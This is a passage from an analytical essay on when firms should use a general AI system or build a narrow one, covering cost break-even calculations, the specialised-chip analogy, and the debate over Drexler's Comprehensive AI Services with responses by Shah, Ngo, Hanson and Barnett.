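| 13 times | 11 months | 2,900 |

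At 1,000 forms a day, a narrow system would recover its $5,500 cost in ten months if prices stayed the same. If the general system's running cost fell at the faster rate, the narrow system would save only about $1,900 before it lost its advantage. If both running costs fell equally quickly, the narrow system would remain cheaper to run, but its savings would shrink over time. Even then, and even if the task lasted forever, the firm would need to process about 2,150 forms a day to recover the $5,500.

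These figures assume that the importer switches to each cheaper model as it appears, and she has to test each one on her own tasks. Exam questions are also an imperfect guide to office work. Nils H. Lehr pointed out in a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article that investors' money allows AI companies to sell at a loss, so some of the price fall may come from subsidies. If the subsidies end, a firm that decided not to build a narrow system could see its bill rise again.

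Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why anyone would commit to an AI service when a better, cheaper one is only weeks or months away. This objection applies more strongly to building than to renting, because a renter benefits from the next price cut and the owner of a finished narrow system may not.

The ski rental rule still works when prices fall, as long as the manager compares the extra cost she has paid so far with what building would cost today. If she builds when the two are equal, she spends at most twice what any other choice would have cost, because building earlier would have cost at least today's price, and building later or never would have meant paying at least as much extra as she already has. At 1,000 forms a day and the faster rate, her extra cost never reaches $5,500, so she never builds unless building gets much cheaper.

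General systems also improve, and they can overtake specialised ones. The best-known case is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg presented in 2023 and trained mainly on its own financial news, filings and prices. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) reports that it beat GPT-3 on financial tasks such as judging the mood of news about a share. GPT-4 then did better than BloombergGPT on specialised financial tasks while remaining good at other tasks. The paper attributes this to GPT-4's larger size, more varied data and greater training effort.

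The case is better evidence about expensive models with broad specialities than about a small form reader. Finance includes many tasks, and developers of general systems had good reasons to improve at most of them, but they are unlikely to work on one importer's rules for handling complaints. A cut in the general system's price also matters little when the narrow system is worth its cost because it makes fewer mistakes. If the general system's extra mistakes cost an average of ten cents per form, making that system free would reduce the narrow system's advantage from 11.8 cents per form to 9.8.

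### Narrow systems get cheaper too

Better and cheaper general models also make narrow ones cheaper to build. He and colleagues give two reasons: agents can carry out more ambitious projects, and each round of trial and error costs less. Labeling training examples with a general model also becomes cheaper. At two cents each, 100,000 labels cost $2,000. A year later, at a thirteenth of the price, they would cost about $150.

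Small base models have improved as well. Belcak and colleagues report that SmolLM2, a family of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, matches 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier in language understanding, instruction following and tool use. A firm can therefore make its narrow system better or cheaper to run by rebuilding it on a newer base model. BloombergGPT was a large investment in one model, but an importer who has kept her labelled forms can fine-tune a better base model whenever one comes out.

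The result depends on which costs fall fastest. After a year of price falls at the faster rate, the general system's extra cost drops from 1.8 cents per form to about 0.14. If the $5,500 falls in the same proportion, to $423, the break-even volume stays at 306,000 forms. But testing and approval need people, and the cost of their labor won't fall thirteenfold. If construction becomes free but testing, selection and switching still cost $2,500, the break-even volume rises to 1.8 million forms.

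If the narrow system also avoids ten cents' worth of mistakes per form, the same changes lower the break-even volume instead, from about 47,000 forms today to about 25,000. So if these trends continue, firms will have less reason to build narrow systems just to save on computing, and more reason to build them for tasks where general systems still make costly mistakes.

### What happened with computer chips

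Chip users have faced a similar choice for decades. A general-purpose processor runs almost any program, while a specialised chip does fewer things much faster. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019) models a user who can buy one specialised chip or spend the same money on a series of improving general processors. The specialised chip is faster at first, but its speed stays the same until the user replaces it. The user should choose whichever option does more computing over the period.

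A specialised chip costs more than a general one because its maker has to recover the design cost from fewer buyers. In 2018, developing one with the latest manufacturing technology cost about $80 million. In the model, specialising therefore pays only above a break-even number of chips, which depends on how much faster the specialised chip is and how quickly general processors improve.

| Specialised chip's initial lead | Chips needed if general processors improve 48% a year | Chips needed if they improve 8% a year |
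|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |

The performance per dollar of general processors rose 48% a year in the early 2000s, but less than 10% a year after 2008. For a specialised chip with a small performance lead over general processors, the slowdown cut the number of chips needed to break even by more than 90%. History fits the model well. Many early supercomputers used specialised hardware, general processors replaced it while they were improving quickly, and specialised chips came back once progress slowed.

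Narrow AI systems should survive rapid progress much better than specialised chips did, at least where testing is cheap, because they are easier to update. A chip's design is fixed once it is manufactured, and designing the next one costs millions, whereas agents can retrain a small model overnight for less than $100. The price of a given level of AI performance does fall far faster than the price of computing ever did, which would make this a terrible time to build narrow systems if they were as hard to update as chips.

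Thompson and Spanuth also describe a feedback loop that the importer's cost model leaves out. Sales of general processors paid for better ones, which attracted more buyers. When users leave for specialised chips, there is less money to improve the general ones, so more users leave. Users who have left are also hard to win back. If a firm with the same 50 tasks moves each of the five large ones to a narrow system after 20,000 uses, its spending on the general system falls from $109,000 to $11,000. If most customers did the same, the provider would have to raise its price or spend less on improvements, and either would make the general system worse value for the small tasks.

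Specialised chips are gaining market share in AI. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Nvidia, whose graphics processors run many kinds of AI model, still has about 70% of the market. But servers with custom chips are forecast to make up 27.8% of shipments in 2026, their highest share since 2023. Shipments of custom chips are expected to grow by 44.6%, compared with 16.1% for graphics processors sold on the open market. The companies commissioning custom chips, such as Google, Amazon and Meta, need so many that they can spread the design cost over enormous volumes. The market as a whole is also growing. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

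This is good evidence that high volume encourages specialisation, but it doesn't mean every office task will get its own model. Google's chips are specialised for the arithmetic in neural networks, and general AI systems use that arithmetic for contracts, complaints and customs forms alike. A narrower chip can therefore make a general AI system cheaper to run.

### Why narrowing is easier than widening

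If the importer starts with a general system and later wants a small model just for reading customs forms, she already has most of what she needs to build it. The general system can already read the forms, and her records contain thousands of examples. She can train the small model on the general system's answers, compare the two on new forms, and send any form the small model can't handle to the general system.

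Suppose instead that she starts with a program built only to read customs forms and wants it to answer complaints as well. The program can't write letters, and her records contain only forms. She has no other system that can already answer complaints, so she has nothing to supply examples or act as a fallback. If she trains the program on complaints, it may get worse at customs forms, just as the language model that learned protein shapes got worse at general exam questions. This kind of loss does little harm when she narrows a general model, because a form reader doesn't need to write letters.

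The difference is smaller for a narrow system that began as a general model. If its developer added an adapter and left the original parameters unchanged, the importer can recover the general model by removing the adapter. Systems that were narrow from the start are the hardest to widen.

Even narrow systems sometimes turn out to have wider uses. Engineers designed graphics processors to draw images, but the same arithmetic is useful in science and in training neural networks. Programmers outside graphics could not easily use the chips until new programming languages appeared, and most ordinary software still cannot run on them. Nobody buying a graphics card for games in the 1990s could have counted on these later uses.

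If the manager stays with the general system too long, she loses 1.8 cents per form, but she can see the loss on her bill and stop it by building a narrow system. If she builds too early, she cannot get back the $5,500 she spent. This is a good reason to start with the general system when she knows little about a task, but only if it can do the work tolerably in the meantime. If its extra mistakes cost another ten cents per form, then under the ski rental rule she should build after about 47,000 forms instead of 306,000. If it gets most forms wrong and each error holds up a container, she should have a person read the forms until a narrow system is ready.

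## Whether building on demand itself needs a general system

The example so far has assumed that the builder of the customs-form reader charges money and takes time. If a builder could make a system for any task the manager named, almost instantly and for almost no money, premise 2 would be false, and she would have little reason to pay for a general system's unused abilities. But a process that could build a good system for every task would itself be very general, so building on demand might only move the generality from the system she uses to whatever makes it.

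### Development as a separate service

Drexler (2019) described such a process in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He was arguing against the expectation that advanced AI would be artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the form of a single agent that improves itself until it can do everything. His main concern was safety, but his alternative, in which AI consists of services, also bears on cost. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation service can know a lot of history, law and chemistry and still fit this definition, because it uses that knowledge only to translate.

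Drexler separates doing a task from learning to do it. We call children intelligent when they learn quickly, and experts intelligent when they do their jobs well. An expert who could no longer form lasting memories might still solve problems brilliantly. AI developers routinely separate the two. They can leave a released system fixed while they train the next version elsewhere, using data from every copy in use. A released translation service, for example, doesn't need to include the tools used to build it.

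Developing a service is then one more task for AI services. They would interpret the user's request, ask about anything unclear, suggest a design, build and test it, and upgrade it later. The collection as a whole would have general ability because it could make a service for any task. By Drexler's definition, the "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services means the same as the "general" in AGI.

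If all this were fast and cheap, it would remove every friction in premise 2. Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. If the importer's Vietnamese customs form fell into a gap between tiles, a development service would fill the gap on demand, using extra data and computing the first time. Broader, slower research services would handle harder cases. To make services easier to select, software would describe each task and each service by a list of numbers, with a task's numbers close to those of the services that suit it. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million entries in milliseconds. A coordinating service would give the user a single interface, so she would hardly notice when she switched services.

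The manager would still have to test a close match on her own forms. People would also want to check how the services had divided up a large job. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, guessed that such checks might delay a cure for cancer by hours or by months, compared with leaving the whole job to one agent. Drexler acknowledges the criticism that many separate systems could be expensive to develop, but replies that developers would build most of them from existing components. For example, a form reader might combine a program that reads Vietnamese with one that looks up tariff codes.

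### What a builder has to know

The main objection to Drexler is that anything able to build a competent system for whatever task comes up must already have broad ability. Suppose the manager asks for "something that tells us which complaints are serious". To interpret this, the builder has to know something about customers, contracts and lawsuits. Wei Dai made a similar point in a comment on Shah's summary, about a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There are few past cases to learn from, and they may be poor guides to the next one. He thought a system based on narrow AI could easily miss what was new about the technology. A general-purpose reasoner might do better, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah replied that he could not say how to build such a service. He was relying on the broad trend of AI doing increasingly complex tasks.

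But a builder doesn't always need the skill it builds into a system. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays chess much better than Magnus Carlsen, though nobody who writes one could beat him. The standard way of training a neural network contains no knowledge of chess or customs forms. A fairly simple process can produce systems for a wide range of tasks, given enough examples and a reliable way to score the answers.

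A new task may come with neither examples of the work nor a reliable way to grade it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even fully automated AI research would run into this problem. He says that for most kinds of work, the available text describes the work or gives advice about it, but doesn't record anyone doing it. Programming is the main exception, because the code is the work. An automated builder also can't tell whether its systems are improving at a task it doesn't yet understand. Reed gives the example of a well-known programming test, where the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

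This is a problem for general systems as well as for Drexler's development services. Reed observes that Claude writes good strategy advice for the board game Dominion without being very good at the game. If nobody has recorded the importer's new task, a general system may sound competent but do it badly. Both a builder and a general system would then need real cases to learn from and somebody to judge the results.

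### Three places where generality can lie

Much of the disagreement comes from applying "general" to different things. A *trained model* is general if it has learned from broad data and contains knowledge useful for many tasks. A *deployed system* is general if its users can give it many tasks. A *process* that produces systems is general if it can produce one for nearly any task.

| Arrangement | Trained model | Deployed system | Process that made it |
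|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that engineers train from scratch | Narrow | Narrow | General, but consists of people |
| Chat model that the importer rents | General | General | General, people with AI tools |
| Form reader that an AI agent fine-tunes from a language model | General | Narrow | General, mostly AI |
| Separate services that AI trains from scratch | Narrow | Narrow | General, mostly AI |

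The process was general long before AI could take part in it, since human engineers can build software for almost anything. But they are slow and expensive, which made premise 2 plausible. Drexler proposes to keep that breadth and remove the delay and expense. In a later essay, *The Platform*, he calls the ability to put new systems into practice "general implementation capacity". He expects AI to make implementation cheaper and faster, though only gradually at first.

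Task uncertainty affects the deployed system, the process for building it, and the model it is built from differently because they are made at different times. Anything that must exist before the task is known has to be useful for many possible tasks, while anything that can be made afterwards can be narrow. If a form reader takes three months to build, the importer needs a deployed system that can cope with the form on the day it arrives. If the reader takes a minute to build and costs a few cents, only the process for building it has to be ready in advance. In either case, if developers make their narrow systems from a model that takes months to train, that model has to be general.

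Task uncertainty is therefore a reason for either the systems people use or the system that builds them to be general, and which one depends on the size of the frictions. Garfinkel's conclusion was about the systems people *use*, so showing that a builder must be general doesn't support it. People could still do their tasks with the narrow systems it builds, just as a carpenter cuts boards with a saw and not with the factory that made it.

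With AI, though, the factory can often do the carpentry. Suppose the builder is itself a general system that can read customs forms for *g* each, and it has to read *k* of them to make and test a narrow reader that costs *c* per form. Even if the rest of the work is free, the narrow reader cannot repay its cost before

*n* = *k* × *g* / (*g* − *c*)

uses. At two cents and 0.2 cents per form, reading 300 forms for a test means at least 333 uses, and labelling 10,000 forms for training means about 11,100. If only 20 forms will ever arrive, the builder would have to make the reader from fewer than 18 of them. So however good such builders become, it will usually be cheaper to have them do rare tasks directly. This doesn't apply to tasks like expert chess, where the builder can make a good player but can't play well itself.

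### Tasks that do not split, and skills that overlap

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. But he doubted that the services would stay competitive once such a system existed.

One reason was that many complex tasks don't divide easily. While writing his essay, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on much of his other knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood the idea would pass it on to one that wrote essays. He objected to requiring that people specify the role of each part of a system, or even understand it,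 though not to the system having parts, because systems that learn their own internal structure tend to do better.

Shah had a similar objection. He thought deep learning had shown that training a system *end to end*, from the raw input to the final answer, works better than dividing the job into steps designed by people. End-to-end training had already proved better in computer vision and language processing. He expected services to come first, since structured approaches are available sooner and need less computing, but he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

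Both objections are better arguments against dividing a task into steps than against building a system that does only that task. A program trained end to end to list the errors in a customs form has no human-designed steps, but it can do nothing else. So the success of end-to-end training in vision doesn't show that the same program should also answer complaints. Ngo's essay is a harder case because it draws on so much background knowledge, but Drexler's translation service also has broad knowledge and does only one job. Tasks like Ngo's are a reason to want a general trained model, which developers could still deploy for one purpose.

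People use mostly the same mental faculties for all their tasks. Ngo also argued that if many AI services needed the same faculties as each other, merging them would be more efficient, especially if the merged system could learn new tasks as fast as people do and so needed no retraining. He thought the merged system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense. The importer's translator, form reader and complaints program all have to understand documents, so on this view she should want one system.

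Copying weakens this argument. An office that needs a variety of work from a few people needs them to be versatile, because they can't copy skills such as reading from one another. But a developer can copy a trained model as often as needed and adapt each copy to a different task. The model has to learn to read only once, and although each copy has its own running costs, it can be small and cheap. So overlapping skills are a strong reason to share training but a weaker reason to share a deployed system. Copying can't replace the ability to take on a new task without any retraining, which is the part of Ngo's argument closest to Garfinkel's.

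Ngo also asked who would combine the services when a new task arrived. He thought combining them would require a broad understanding of the world. He expected Drexler to reply that the overseer doing this would itself consist of services, in which case they would disagree only about how well such an arrangement could compete.

### Hanson on the size of services

Hanson answered these critics with an argument from the economics of firms. He described them as expecting efficiency to create large "lumps", sets of tasks that are much cheaper to do together. Marx and Engels similarly expected that under capitalism one main monopolist would dominate each industry, and that these monopolists would then merge into a few giant firms. Most scholars no longer expect this. A firm does better to make something itself if the work needs tight coordination with its main decisions, or if it would be hard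 to write a useful contract with an outside supplier. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought newcomers made the same mistake about software when they underestimated how hard it is to build large systems without much internal structure.

By Hanson's test, one system should probably both translate the importer's contract and find its delivery dates, because both tasks depend on the exact wording of the same document. Checking customs forms and planning delivery routes are largely unrelated, so they could go to separate systems. A separate form reader is also easy to order, because she can specify what it must do. She can't do that for replies to angry customers, so Hanson's reasoning would favour keeping that job in a system that already has information about her business.

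The analogy is less reliable as a prediction about AI. Large firms have to supervise and motivate thousands of employees, but a language model can learn another language without another layer of managers. A firm's size is also weak evidence of how broad its systems are, because one company can run a million narrow services. A reader of Matthew Barnett's later post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

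### A trillion dollars per task

Barnett wrote that post more than four years after Drexler's report, which came out shortly before GPT-2 and didn't discuss foundation models. He had the impression from the report that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. Training from scratch made some sense when it took little computing, but it becomes extremely wasteful when good performance takes an enormous amount.

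He illustrated this with invented numbers. In one world, automating each task costs $1 trillion. In the other, developers spend $999 billion once on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task.

| Number of tasks | Every system from scratch | One general model, then adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

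The costs are equal for one task, but the shared model reduces the total by almost half for two tasks and by nearly 99% for a hundred. In effect, the table shows how much Ngo's overlapping skills save.

None of this saving comes from uncertainty, since a developer who knew all hundred tasks in advance would save just as much. But the general model also lets developers do most of the work before they know what the task will be. If they spend $1 billion a day, a system made from scratch is ready 1,000 days after its task comes up, while an adapted one is ready the next day because the first 999 days of work are already done. The shared model therefore reduces the delay in premise 2 as well as the cost, but only because somebody has already paid for a general model.

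Barnett's numbers are based on the assumption that each task needs nearly everything in the general model. If a narrow system cost only $10 billion to build from scratch, the general model would not pay for itself until the 111th task ($999 billion divided by the $9 billion saved on each). For tasks such as predicting late deliveries from a small table of shipping records, it might never pay for itself.

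Barnett expected many deployed systems to be specialised even when they are built from a general model, because general models cost more to run. After fine-tuning a model for a task, a developer will want to compress it as far as possible while it still works acceptably, and how far that is depends on the task. An AI doing a chief executive's job might benefit from being extremely general, whereas translation probably needs far less computing power. In his revised view, then, the trained model is general, but whether the deployed system should be depends on the kind of cost comparison the importer has been making.

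Drexler largely accepted this change. In his retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but large language models had shown that a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex, though it did not quite defeat it. His new principle was "Generality facilitates specialization", and he pointed out that developers still adapt these models to particular tasks to get better performance, lower costs and more reliable behaviour.

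One reader of Barnett's post thought even the revised picture gave Drexler too much credit. The reader argued that AI could have developed into a market of modular services, but three big labs had instead produced three big models, and every copy of ChatGPT was the same. Barnett agreed that GPT-4's lack of modularity counted against Drexler, but replied that human assistants can also be highly general and people still divide up their work. Anthropic's usage data give each side some support, since consumers' requests have become more varied while requests from firms' own software have become more concentrated.

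### Measuring how fast a system learns

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing generality as the goal of AI research with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills, because they argue that any list of tasks is incomplete, so testing skills one by one would never end. François Chollet similarly defined intelligence in 2019 by how efficiently a system acquires skills. But Goldfeder and colleagues don't want to call such a system general, and they reject Chollet's use of human intelligence as the benchmark.

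Fast learning is close to what the importer needs when she doesn't know her future tasks, because it keeps creation costs low and delays short. But the system must also be able to learn the tasks that actually arise. One that can master any new board game within a minute may still be unable to learn her customs forms. Goldfeder and colleagues also care about the range of tasks a system can learn. They add that specialising in many different tasks requires generic knowledge, which they expect models to acquire from large amounts of unlabelled data. A fast learner with a wide range and generic knowledge is general in two of the three places, the trained model and the process, so to that extent the new name describes much the same thing.

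Learners can still differ in what the importer runs after the learning is over. GPT-3 could already pick up a task from its prompt, but it ran at full size every time. Another learner might take longer but produce a small program for that one task. Suppose the first kind needs ten examples and then costs two cents per form, while the second needs 3,000 examples and then costs 0.2 cents. The first learns much faster, but a million forms would cost $20,000 with it, compared with $2,000 plus the cost of learning with the second. If only ten forms arrive each day, the second takes 300 days just to collect its examples. Judging the two by learning speed alone would therefore work for a rare task but might pick the wrong one for a common task.

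A system can also be broad without learning quickly. *Large Language Models Are General* argues that improving these models' knowledge is more piecemeal than most people realise. Reed cites a company whose engineers each spend about a week building a training exercise to correct one observed failure in a leading model. If most of a general system's skills came from patches like these, the importer could infer little from its breadth about how it would handle a task no patch covers. She would learn more by measuring how long it takes to become reliable at a new task.

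### What the builders are today

Today, general systems build narrow ones. In work by Rank and colleagues, Claude trained small models for single tests, and the agents in ForgeSystem write software for one model on one type of chip. In *Import AI 482*, Clark describes AscendGYM, a benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute meant to help AI write custom kernels for Huawei's chips. Kernels are easy to check automatically, so the builder gets the feedback that Reed says is missing for most work.

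The builder itself can be narrow. The hypernetworks described earlier only turn a description of a skill into an adapter. But the adapter works only with a language model that already has broad knowledge, so this approach still depends on a general model. Training every service from scratch could avoid that dependence, but it would require data for each new task and lose the savings in Barnett's example.

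For now, the importer's choice is less stark than the debate between Drexler and his critics suggests. The agent that would build her form reader runs on the same kind of model she already rents for two cents a form. She can have the rented model read the first few hundred forms, and have the agent build the reader only if more keep coming. That could change if suppliers found it more profitable to stop renting out their general models and sell only the narrow systems those models build. She would then have to order a separate system even for a task that comes up twenty times, and the supplier's price and delivery time would matter again.
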